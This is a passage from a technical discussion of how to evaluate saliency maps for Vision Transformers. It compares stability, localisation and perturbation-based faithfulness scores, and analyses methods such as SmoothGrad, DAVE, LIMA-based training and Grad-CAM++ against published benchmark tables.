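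SaCo handles redundancy especially badly because it removes each group on its own. If A and B are in different groups, removing either group has no effect. SaCo counts ties as agreement, so if all the effects are exactly zero, any map with unequal groups scores a perfect 1. In a real network, tiny fluctuations would break the ties and make the score almost arbitrary. Cumulative deletion reveals the redundancy because it eventually removes both patches. This requires mixing the effects of different groups, which Wu and colleagues criticise.

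Shi and colleagues could mask more than half the patches of a ViT-B/16 without reducing accuracy if they chose the right patches. Many single removals will therefore have small effects, and a SaCo score may depend on differences too small to matter.

### Images with known causes

Synthetic images allow a researcher to remove part of an object without leaving a hole. With FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, the researcher can render a bird again without its beak, for example, and the background appears where the beak was. If the training images also include birds with missing parts, such an image is familiar to the network. Nishankar and colleagues list FunnyBirds as a benchmark for convolutional networks and plain ViTs.

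Rendering also makes redundancy easier to handle. A bird with five removable parts has only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of visible and missing parts, so the researcher can run the network on all of them and compute exact Shapley values for the parts. A photograph divided into 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ combinations, which is too many to run.

However, knowing how the images were made doesn't reveal what the network learned. Suppose one species always has a red beak and a long tail, and another always has a yellow beak and a short tail. A network can classify every bird by its beak alone. A faithful map for that network leaves the tail blank, although the tail is part of what defines the species. The map should therefore be compared with how the network responds when each part is missing. Jain and colleagues mention a partial solution from Zhou and colleagues (2021), which is to modify a dataset so that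 a model can perform well only by relying on known features.

The results may not carry over to photographs. A saliency method may do well on a ViT that distinguishes rendered birds by a few separate parts, yet fail on one that uses textures and backgrounds to distinguish a thousand classes. Results on synthetic images are most convincing when a method fails, because the researcher can then rule out the usual explanation that the altered images were strange.

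### Models that learn with parts missing

Training on images with missing patches also makes such patches familiar to the model. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with half of the image patches blacked out, the deletion test could distinguish the model's own LIME map from the other three. ROAR, an earlier procedure by Hooker and colleagues, also retrains models on images with missing pixels before measuring the effect of removal.

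Retraining produces a different network, which may rely on different evidence. If the original network recognises dogs by their heads, a network retrained on many images with the heads hidden may learn to use the legs as well. A saliency map that highlights the head would be faithful to the original network but could score poorly in a deletion test on the new one. The test is valid for the original only if both networks rely on the same evidence.

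This problem disappears if the model people use is the one trained with missing parts, because the researcher then explains and tests the same network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model trained to reconstruct masked words. They state that masked training makes inputs with parts removed familiar to the model "by construction". This is the developers' own claim about a language model, and it would need testing on images.

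Random masks in training may also differ from the masks in a deletion test. Deleting the most salient patches often removes a large block of neighbouring patches. If training hides each patch independently with a probability of one half, it hides all of a given block of 20 patches in only about one image in a million. Training would have to include large connected gaps to make the model familiar with them.

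### One map for two models

In the earlier example, one classifier recognises cows by the animal, another recognises them by the grass, and a segmenter outlines the cow without using either classifier. For the same photographs, the segmenter's maps get the same stability, class sensitivity and localisation scores for both classifiers, as long as the prediction filter keeps the same pairs.

SaCo can tell the two cases apart. Suppose the cow, the grass and the sky each fill a third of the image. The segmenter gives the cow a salience of 1 and the rest 0:

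| Region | Salience | Effect on the first classifier | Effect on the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the first classifier, the cow has a larger effect than either of the other regions, so SaCo is 1. For the second, one comparison agrees with the map and the other contradicts it, so SaCo is 0. Perturbation tests can reveal this difference because they compare the map with the model's output. Unlike stability and class consistency, they can provide direct evidence that a map fails to describe the effects of a particular kind of removal.

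The perfect score for the first classifier means that the map describes that classifier's response to these removals, at least in order. The score doesn't show that the segmenter is a reliable way to explain classifiers, because the segmenter produced the map without using one. To test the method, the researcher needs to take several models that use different evidence for the same images and test each model's map on all of them. Jain and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tried the maps of a twin network and of another architecture on the ViT. A map from another model is a more demanding control than a random map, because it can be smooth, centred on the object and plausible, and still be wrong for the model being tested.

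## What happens when methods and models are tuned for stability

Researchers can make saliency maps more stable either by averaging the maps of a fixed model or by changing the model so that its maps vary less. Averaging is meant to describe the same computation better, whereas changing the model alters the computation that the maps describe. Perturbation tests let researchers check whether a more stable map is also more faithful.

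### When a map changes faster than the model

A good argument for stability is that a saliency method whose predictions vary much more than the model's output must be wrong somewhere. Suppose two nearly identical images lose the same patch, and the logit falls by 1.0 for one and 1.1 for the other. If a saliency method predicts drops of 0.2 and 1.8, at least one prediction must be off by 0.75 or more. In general, if the predicted drops differ by D and the actual drops differ by d, at least one prediction has an error of (D − d)/2 or more. Yeh and colleagues similarly prove that if a map is much more sensitive than the model around some input, the map's infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

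Gradients are prone to this problem. Take a model with one input and the output

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$$

If a model outputs x + 0.001 sin(1000x), the sine ripple changes the output by at most 0.001, but the gradient, 1 + cos(1000x), swings between 0 and 2. Lowering x by 1 always lowers the output by about 1, yet the gradient predicts a drop of anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on the exact value of x. Averaging the gradient over a few ripples gives 1, so the smoothed map is both more stable and more accurate than the raw gradient.

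The argument does not hold where the model's response changes as much as the map does. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) should change abruptly when the other feature becomes the larger one.

### The smoothing theorem

SmoothGrad is one case of a smoothed map, which has the general form

$$M_k(x) = \int M(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

where the kernel k gives each nearby input z its weight. Yeh and colleagues prove that the Max-Sensitivity of the smoothed map at x is no larger than the weighted average of the original map's Max-Sensitivity at the neighbours. This doesn't guarantee an improvement at every point. If x lies in a calm region beside a sharp bend, smoothing brings some of the bend into its map.

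Their theorem on infidelity needs more conditions. Let e(z) be the error made by using a neighbour's map to predict the effect of a perturbation I on x:

$$e(z) = I^\top M(z) - [f(x) - f(x-I)]$$

Two constants compare other quantities with the average of e(z)² over neighbours and perturbations. C₁ is the ratio for the squared difference between the model's responses at z and at x, so it is small when the model reacts to I in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood. C₂ is the ratio for the squared error that remains after averaging e(z) over the neighbours. It is 1 if all neighbours make the same error and 0 if their errors cancel. Both constants are the largest such ratio over all x. The theorem is

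$$\text{Infidelity}(M_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{Infidelity}(M, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

Smoothing therefore lowers infidelity below the neighbours' average if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. For example, if C₁ = 0.04, C₂ has to be below 0.6. The published condition allows C₁ to be as high as 1/√2, but this must be a mistake, because the right-hand side is negative when C₁ is above 1/4, and infidelity can't be negative.

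In the ripple example, both constants are close to zero. But if a method marks the cat instead of the dog in every noisy copy, the errors don't cancel, and the average is just as wrong.

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These are some of their results, with lower values better in every column:

| Data and method | Max-Sensitivity before | After smoothing | Infidelity before | After smoothing |
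|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × image | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × image | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

They conclude that smoothing improves both infidelity and sensitivity for every method and dataset, although some of the printed values are tied. On MNIST, fidelity improved by a large margin. On ImageNet, which is closer to the usual ViT setting, sensitivity fell by about half or more, while infidelity hardly changed. The map they optimised for removing squares from the image had the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, but was also the least stable in the comparison, with a Max-Sensitivity of 1.33.

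They also asked 16 people to use the maps. Each picture had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and one model relied only on the animal while another relied only on the caption. Participants had to say which half the model used, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%. Their accuracy was 88% with a map optimised for removing either half. The study is small, but it suggests that smoothing can improve a map's fidelity score without making it more useful for finding out what the model relies on.

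### Too much averaging

More noise eventually makes a map worse. The example is again max(x₁, x₂), at the input (1.0, 0.2). Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 0.8, and setting the second to zero has no effect. The table gives the smoothed gradient at several noise levels σ and its infidelity for these two removals. The third column gives the fastest rate at which the map can change anywhere, 0.56/σ.

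| σ | Map at (1.0, 0.2) | Fastest change anywhere | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | unbounded | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | (0.87, 0.13) | 1.13 | 0.003 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.06 | 0.043 |

Stability improves with each increase in σ in the table. Infidelity falls at first, because some averaging captures how the second feature takes over once the first is removed. By σ = 2, infidelity is slightly higher than with no smoothing. With still more noise, the map approaches (0.5, 0.5) for every input, which gives half the credit to a feature whose removal has no effect.

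A stability score can't identify the best σ in this table, since more noise always improves it. Subhash and colleagues point out that a strict limit on how fast maps may change also suppresses their response to small perturbations that alter the prediction. They recommend maximising robustness subject to a constraint on faithfulness. For a smoothed method, that means choosing σ with a perturbation test on the unaltered image.

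### Medians instead of means

An average is sensitive to a few extreme maps. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Mao and colleagues, 2022) proposed MeTFA, which estimates each feature's median score over noisy copies of the input. Counting how many copies score above a threshold gives an exact test with few samples. If the true median were at the threshold, each copy would have an even chance of exceeding it, so nine or more out of ten would exceed it only 1.1% of the time. MeTFA can mark features that are significantly above or below a threshold, or compute a confidence interval for the median and average the scores inside it.

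When a model really does switch between features, the median over noisy copies can preserve the switch, while the mean smooths it out. For max(x₁, x₂) with σ = 0.1, the mean gradient is almost the same at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). The median of the first feature's score is 1 at the first input and 0 at the second, because slightly more than half of each input's noisy copies stay on the same side of the switch as the input. MeTFA would need about 1,200 copies to detect this slight majority at the 95% level, and with fewer its interval would contain both 0 and 1.

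Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA with gradients, LIME, RISE and other methods. They report large gains in stability and only a slight effect on ordinary faithfulness for the original image. Faithfulness clearly improved on new "robust" metrics, which measure insertion and deletion under noise. These metrics suit a user who cares about noisy versions of the image, but they measure what MeTFA was designed to improve. The confidence interval covers only the variation caused by noise, so a method that always draws the same disc would have an interval of zero width.

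### DAVE and the patch grid

Pixel-level maps of ViTs often show a grid that follows the borders of the patches. *DAVE* removes this pattern by combining averaging with a modified gradient. The method treats each layer as a matrix L(X) that depends on the layer's input X and then multiplies it. In an attention layer, L contains the attention weights. Leaving out constant biases, the derivative has two parts:

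$$D F(X) = L(X) + \big(D L(X)\big)X$$

L(X) is what the layer does to its input, and the other term is how L itself changes when the input changes. DAVE drops that term, which can be large and noisy, by holding the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation gates fixed during the backward pass. It then averages the result W over 50 altered copies of the image:

$$M(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\big[\tau^{-1}\,W(\tau(x+\epsilon))\big]\odot x$$

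Here τ is a random combination of a horizontal flip, a rotation of up to 20 degrees and a shift of up to 10% of the image, and ε is noise. After each backward pass, the method reverses τ so that the objects line up again. The patch borders stay fixed while the image moves, so after realignment they land in different places and largely average out.

The model stays fixed, so DAVE is easy to compare with other methods. On ViT-B/16, DAVE scored 60.2% in the Grid Pointing Game, against 58.4% for AttnLRP, the next best method. Its lead was much larger on DeiT-III, a ViT trained differently (65.8% against 53.8%). In the energy-based game on ViT-B/16, Transformer Attribution scored 80.8%, against 78.6% for DAVE.

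*DAVE* tests faithfulness by deleting the least salient pixels first. On both ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III, the target class's probability stayed high longest with DAVE's ranking, which is evidence that the pixels it ranks lowest matter little. The curves measure the model's output as pixels are removed and don't compare two attribution maps, although the paper describes their flatness as stability under deletion.

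The evidence for attribution stability is weaker. It consists of example images rotated by 5 degrees or shifted by 20 and 8 pixels, with no numerical score. DAVE already averages over changes of this size, including shifts of up to 10%, or 22 pixels in a 224-pixel image, so similar maps are expected by construction. DAVE also flips half its copies at random, so the maps for an image and its mirror image are exact reflections of each other, apart from sampling error. If a ViT used the animal in one and the grass in the other, DAVE would hide the difference.

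The noise is also stronger than the paper's description of it as "small" suggests. For ordinary ViTs, the noisiest copies are the original image multiplied by 0.5, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the image has been scaled to unit variance, three quarters of the variance in such a copy is noise. The average may therefore partly reflect how the model processes images it no longer recognises.

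Holding the attention fixed can also remove real dependence from the attribution. Suppose the logit is A × g(B), where patch A supplies the evidence and patch B determines whether the model attends to A. Removing either patch reduces the logit to zero. A backward pass that treats g(B) as fixed gives B no credit, and averaging more copies doesn't change that. Removing patches that DAVE scores near zero but the full gradient scores highly could test how much this matters for a trained ViT.

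### Defining faithfulness as stability

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) builds stability into its definition of a faithful ViT. For every perturbation up to a radius R, the model has to meet two conditions:

1. At least a share β of the k highest attention scores stay in the top k.
2. The distribution of predicted probabilities changes by no more than γ, as measured by the Rényi divergence, a distance between distributions.

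Neither condition compares the attention scores with the effect of removing a patch, so a ViT that produced the same attention scores and the same prediction for every image would meet both perfectly. A more realistic model could also meet both while giving high attention to a patch that adds almost nothing to the output because its value vector is close to zero. The definition therefore describes a robust model with stable attention, but doesn't establish whether that attention is faithful in the usual sense.

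To meet the definition, the paper adds Gaussian noise to the image, denoises it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the ViT. In experiments with ViT, DeiT and Swin, the resulting systems were more robust to perturbations than the baselines. But the attention map now reflects the whole pipeline of noise, denoiser and classifier. It might not apply to the same ViT without the denoiser, because the denoiser may alter details that the classifier depends on.

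The mathematical guarantee also has a gap. According to *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, the proof relies on a criterion, "utility robustness", that the original paper neither defines nor includes among its conditions for faithfulness.

### Training a ViT to keep its evidence

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*. They object that earlier training methods made gradient-based maps agree without ensuring that the model used the same evidence. They take their training signal from LIMA, a search method that measures the model's output on parts of an image.

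LIMA divides the image into regions and adds them one by one to a blank image. At each step it picks the region that most improves a score q. The score rises when the visible regions support the predicted class and when the rest of the image, on its own, no longer does. The search stops once the class's score reaches 0.7. The training procedure then transforms the image, for example by flipping it, and requires the model to prefer the corresponding regions r₁*, r₂*, … in the same order:

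$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \text{mean over } i, r \text{ of } \max\big(0,\; q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.7 - F_c(S) + \delta\big)$$

In the ranking term, r runs over the other candidate regions at step i, and δ is a margin. In the stopping term, $F_c(S)$ is the class's score when only the chosen regions S are visible. The extra terms apply only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently and for which the chosen regions are small. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the results were:

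| Model | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, before | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B/16, after | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L/16, before | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L/16, after | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

Every measure of the maps improved, and accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. However, LIMA supplied both the training signal and the maps used for all three scores. The stopping term also trains the model to recognise a class from a few visible regions, which is close to what an insertion test measures. Insertion scores can therefore improve because the model classifies partial images better, even if the map is no better at finding the model's evidence.

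Part of the rise in LIMA's stability score after training, from 0.14 to 0.27, could come from smaller regions alone. The score is the Jaccard index of the regions selected before and after a flip. When their union covers more than two thirds of the image, Jiao and colleagues multiply the score by the share of the image left uncovered. Before training, LIMA's regions on ViT-B/16 covered 55% of the image on average. Two unrelated regions of that size would have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.38, which the penalty reduces to 0.08. After training, the regions were smaller, though the paper gives their average area as 24%, 31% or 37% in different tables for what seems to be the same model. Unrelated regions of those sizes would score between 0.14 and 0.23, with no penalty.

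Area is only part of the explanation, though. When training scored regions only by the model's overall confidence, the area stayed at 55% and stability still reached 0.25. Insertion barely changed, at 0.462. Corresponding regions had become more alike after a flip without becoming much more sufficient for the prediction.

The results are less favourable with a different saliency method. With LIMA, the pointing-game score on ViT-B/16 rose from 0.824 to 0.891. With Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method not used in this training, it fell slightly from 0.866 to 0.864, although the energy-based score rose from 0.740 to 0.750. On ViT-L/16, both Grad-ECLIP scores improved. These are localisation scores, and the paper doesn't report stability, insertion or deletion with Grad-ECLIP.

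The best evidence that the model itself changed is its accuracy on unfamiliar images. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings, ViT-B/16 improved from 36.1% to 40.9%, compared with 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The loss used no ObjectNet images. For two convolutional networks, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, stretched or rescaled images rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points. The paper claims a similar gain for the ViT but gives no figures for those transformations.

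Even a real improvement of this kind doesn't better explain the original ViT. In one of the paper's examples, the original model's saliency map moves from a motorcycle to the road when the image shifts. If the model did start to rely on the road, the unstable map was a useful warning, and it still applies to any copy of the original in use.

### Training the map towards the object

Training can also push a saliency map towards the annotated object. This targets plausibility rather than stability, but it raises the same question of whether the model changes along with its map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied such training in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet.

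The experiments used pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds, with an added shortcut that matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. Two training objectives acted on the gradient map, one by penalising saliency outside the object and the other by rewarding similarity between the map and the object's mask. Another objective, Sufficiency, trained the model on copies of the images that showed only the object, without acting on the map.

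Constraining the saliency map raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. To measure reliance without a saliency map, Dembinsky and colleagues also showed the models either the object or the shortcut alone. Sufficiency gave the most consistent shift towards the object when the shortcut was a square or a background, but worked less well for the tint, which also covers the object.

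The paper measured fidelity by comparing deletion in both orders, giving most weight to the earliest steps. On the ResNet18, constraining the map improved fidelity mainly for gradient-based methods, and only in some settings. On the ViT, fidelity improved more often, especially for methods such as LIME and occlusion that started with low scores, but no objective was consistently best. The paper gives detailed figures for the ResNet18 and describes the ViT results as qualitatively similar.

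In one ResNet18 experiment, the coloured square matched the class in 95% of training images, and the researchers trained with all their objectives combined. The model became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the object, and its maps fell more on the object. Fidelity nevertheless decreased for every saliency method. The researchers suggest that training moved the maps further towards the object than it moved the model's reliance. The original maps had marked the square, which was less plausible but closer to what the original model used.

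Plausibility gains were also strongest for the gradient method used in training and closely related methods, and weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. The results with LIMA and Grad-ECLIP show the same pattern. If a model has started to rely on different evidence, methods that work in different ways should tend to detect the change. A gain limited to the method used in training is more likely to be a change in what that method displays.

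### Old maps on new models

For a fixed model, a gain in stability is informative if it extends to changes outside the averaging range and fidelity on the original image doesn't fall. For example, DAVE's stability could be tested with JPEG compression or a 40-pixel shift, and its fidelity with deletion in both orders. If stability improves only for the rotations and shifts included in the average, the improvement simply follows from the method's formula.

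Retraining calls for a test that separates the map from the model. A researcher can take the maps of both models and run each through the insertion test on both. In the table below, the top-left and bottom-right values are those of Jiao and colleagues for ViT-B/16, rounded, and the other two are invented:

| | Tested on the original model | Tested on the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Map from the original model** | 0.45 | 0.66 |
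| **Map from the retrained model** | 0.44 | 0.68 |

With these numbers, the old map would score 0.66 on the new model, so nearly all the improvement would come from the new model needing fewer visible regions. If the old map had scored 0.45 on both models, the improvement would come from the new map matching the retrained model better. The usual comparison of 0.45 with 0.68 can't distinguish the two cases.

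## How the scores compare on the same Vision Transformers

Testing whether more stable methods also tend to be more faithful requires stability and perturbation scores for many methods on the same model and images. Nishankar and colleagues published such scores in August 2026 for thirteen methods on up to eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet-S images. They explained only the predicted class, so their only measure of class consistency is localisation.

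### Thirteen methods on one ViT-B/16

The table gives the results for ViT-B/16, starting with the most stable method. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, while SmoothGrad takes their mean. The Faithfulness Estimate hides pixels in groups of 448, in order of saliency, and correlates each group's saliency with the change in the model's output. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Sparseness is near 0 for a flat map and near 1 if a few pixels hold almost all the saliency.

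| Method | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Pointing game | Faithfulness Estimate | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.090 | 0.64 | −0.120 | 0.126 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.73 | 0.089 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.85 | −0.034 | 0.406 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.83 | −0.025 | 0.692 |
| Occlusion | 0.995 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.476 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.110 | 0.64 | 0.016 | 0.650 |
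| GradientSHAP | 1.420 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.660 |
| LIME | 1.677 | 0.87 | −0.051 | 0.870 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.93 | 0.013 | 0.706 |
| Gradient | 2.692 | 0.65 | −0.050 | 0.640 |
| Input × Gradient | 3.291 | 0.64 | −0.083 | 0.677 |
| VarGrad | 16.413 | 0.76 | −0.039 | 0.783 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.176 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.593 |

Attention rollout is the most stable method and has the worst Faithfulness Estimate. Its peak lands in the object's bounding box barely more often than a random point, which scored 0.61. RISE is almost as stable but has the best Faithfulness Estimate.

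To summarise all thirteen methods, let d be the difference between a method's rank for stability and its rank for the Faithfulness Estimate. The squared differences sum to 300, so the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 300}{13 \times 168} = 0.18$$

Rollout alone contributes 144 of the 300. Without it, the correlation between stability and the Faithfulness Estimate is 0.50. The comparison should include Rollout because ranking it first is stability's worst mistake. There is a case for leaving it out, since it takes no target class. The pointing game correlates even less with the Faithfulness Estimate than stability does, at 0.05.

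Thirteen methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If we treat them as a random sample, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from −0.4 to 0.7, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

### Stable because they are flat

Stability correlates more strongly with the flatness of the maps than with the Faithfulness Estimate. The rank correlation between low Max-Sensitivity and low sparseness is 0.58, and the two most stable methods have by far the flattest maps. Nishankar and colleagues note that rollout's stability comes with nearly flat maps that don't localise the object.

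RISE may also benefit from an offset. Because it averages random masks, even an irrelevant pixel gets roughly the average score, and important pixels score only slightly higher. A large constant makes any change look small in proportion, as it did when we added 10 to the four-patch map.

Nishankar and colleagues state that they scaled each map to between 0 and 1, which would remove the offset. But if sparseness is the Gini coefficient, a value of 0.023 on a scaled map would mean that two random pixels differ on average by less than 5% of the full range. That is implausible for a map that fills the range, so they may not have used scaled maps for every metric. The offset can't explain RISE's good Faithfulness Estimate, because that metric is a correlation, and adding a constant to a map doesn't change it.

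RISE and occlusion have the two best Faithfulness Estimates, perhaps because they compute their scores by hiding parts of the image, as the metric does. LIME also hides parts of the image, but it ranks eleventh.

### The same comparison on eight networks

Eleven of the methods run on all eight networks. The correlation between stability and the Faithfulness Estimate for these methods, calculated from the published scores, varies widely:

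| Network | Type | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain ViT | 0.58 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.45 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 0.30 |
| MaxViT-S | Local and global attention | 0.19 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | −0.21 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced grid | −0.39 |

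With eleven methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for ResNet-50 does. Agreement between stability and the Faithfulness Estimate on a ResNet doesn't show that stability can replace the estimate on other models. On PVT-v2, the more stable of two methods has the worse estimate more often than not.

### The instability of Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ has the worst mean stability on ViT-B/16, but a few images account for much of this. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradient with a separate weight for each position (i, j):

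$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 F_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 F_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k \dfrac{\partial^3 F_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

The two terms in the denominator can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If the numerator is 1 and a small change to the image moves the denominator from 0.1 to 0.01, the weight jumps from 10 to 100. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens more often with global attention, where every token affects the logit through the same softmax. In Swin-B, which restricts attention to windows, Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM have almost the same Max-Sensitivity (0.206 and 0.204). This fits their account, but they infer the near-cancellation from such comparisons and don't report the denominators.

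Both methods were also measured again on 100 images. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a mean of 18.1 but a median of 2.03. The worst image scored 523, which alone adds about 5 to the mean, and the method gave a constant map for another 12 images. The median is still eight times Grad-CAM's 0.24, so Grad-CAM++ is less stable, but its score on a typical image is far below the mean of 17.2.

The repeat used a different implementation of Grad-CAM, and its mean Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27. Using the new score would move Grad-CAM from ninth to third in the table but barely change the correlation with the Faithfulness Estimate, which would be 0.17. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the lower score to the software and the choice of layer, although they describe the same layer both times.

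### From boxes to exact masks

Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of saliency inside the object's exact mask, its scores on the three networks were only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. The chance level is also much lower on this measure, at 0.18, so Grad-CAM's maps still put about three times as much saliency on the object as a flat map would.

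They conclude that scoring against a bounding box had inflated Grad-CAM's results. The box explains only part of the difference, because the new score also counts the whole map, while the pointing game uses only its highest pixel. Running the pointing game with the exact masks would separate the two effects.

The choice of score matters most for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16. Its pointing-game score of 0.49 is below chance and the lowest of all thirteen methods. Yet 44% of its saliency falls inside the mask, second only to Grad-CAM's 56% among the six gradient and CAM methods with a mask score. A method fails the pointing game on an image if the most salient token is in the background, even if most of the bright area is on the object.

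### How noisy the benchmark is

The settings for faithfulness correlation help explain why it barely distinguished between the methods. For each image, Nishankar and colleagues altered 20 sets of 224 pixels. Each set has fewer pixels than a single 16 by 16 patch, so altering one may barely change the model's output. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, and the median standard deviation between images in the benchmark was almost the same, at 0.234.

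They confirmed this with a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. The p-value was 0.57 for faithfulness correlation and 0.011 for the Faithfulness Estimate, but correcting for the five metrics raised the second value to 0.055, just short of significance. They consider the result inconclusive and suspect that eight networks were too few.

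The low correlation of 0.18 doesn't prove that stability is irrelevant to faithfulness, because noise in either score pulls a correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variance in the Faithfulness Estimate reflected real differences between methods, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

Taking absolute values makes the Faithfulness Estimate less accurate for methods with signed scores. Suppose hiding the dog lowers the "dog" logit by 0.8, hiding the cat raises it by 0.4, and hiding the wall has no effect. A map that scores these regions 0.8, −0.4 and 0 has a correlation of 1 with the drops in the logit. Taking absolute values reduces the correlation to 0.65. Grad-CAM is unaffected because its scores are never negative.

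The Max-Sensitivity scores are also limited, because each is the largest change among only three perturbations per image. The experiments used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

Some columns may also be based on fewer images than stated. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. This would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 images. The ViT-B/16 column doesn't have this pattern.

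### A second benchmark with different winners

At the XAI4CV workshop in 2026, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared eleven methods on a ViT-Base, a ResNet-50 and the image encoder of CLIP. They used only correctly classified images and found that robustness varied far more between methods than faithfulness did. These are some of their ViT-Base results on ImageNet:

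| Method | Sensitivity | Infidelity | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.152 | 0.095 | 0.493 | 0.150 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | 0.093 | 0.404 | 0.143 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.289 | 0.090 | 0.390 | 0.068 |
| Random-direction Integrated Gradients | 0.316 | 0.094 | 0.240 | 0.169 |
| Gradient | 0.336 | 0.096 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
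| Guided Backpropagation | 0.338 | 0.098 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.400 | 0.095 | 0.525 | 0.138 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.897 | 0.095 | 0.406 | 0.142 |

Across all eleven methods, sensitivity ranges from 0.152 to 0.897, but infidelity only from 0.090 to 0.101. The narrow infidelity range may be due more to the test than to the methods. Random-direction Integrated Gradients, which follows random paths instead of the usual straight line, was included as a lower bound. It is among the worst methods on insertion and deletion but has the third-best infidelity.

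The rows for Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient give an idea of the noise in the scores. Guided Backpropagation changes only the backward pass through ReLU units, and a standard ViT has none, so the two methods should produce the same maps. Their insertion and deletion scores are identical, but their infidelity scores differ by 0.002, nearly a fifth of the range in the table.

Insertion and deletion are therefore better scores to compare with stability. Across the eleven methods, stability has a rank correlation of −0.12 with insertion and 0.09 with deletion. Both correlations are close to the 0.18 in the larger benchmark, but they are again too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship.

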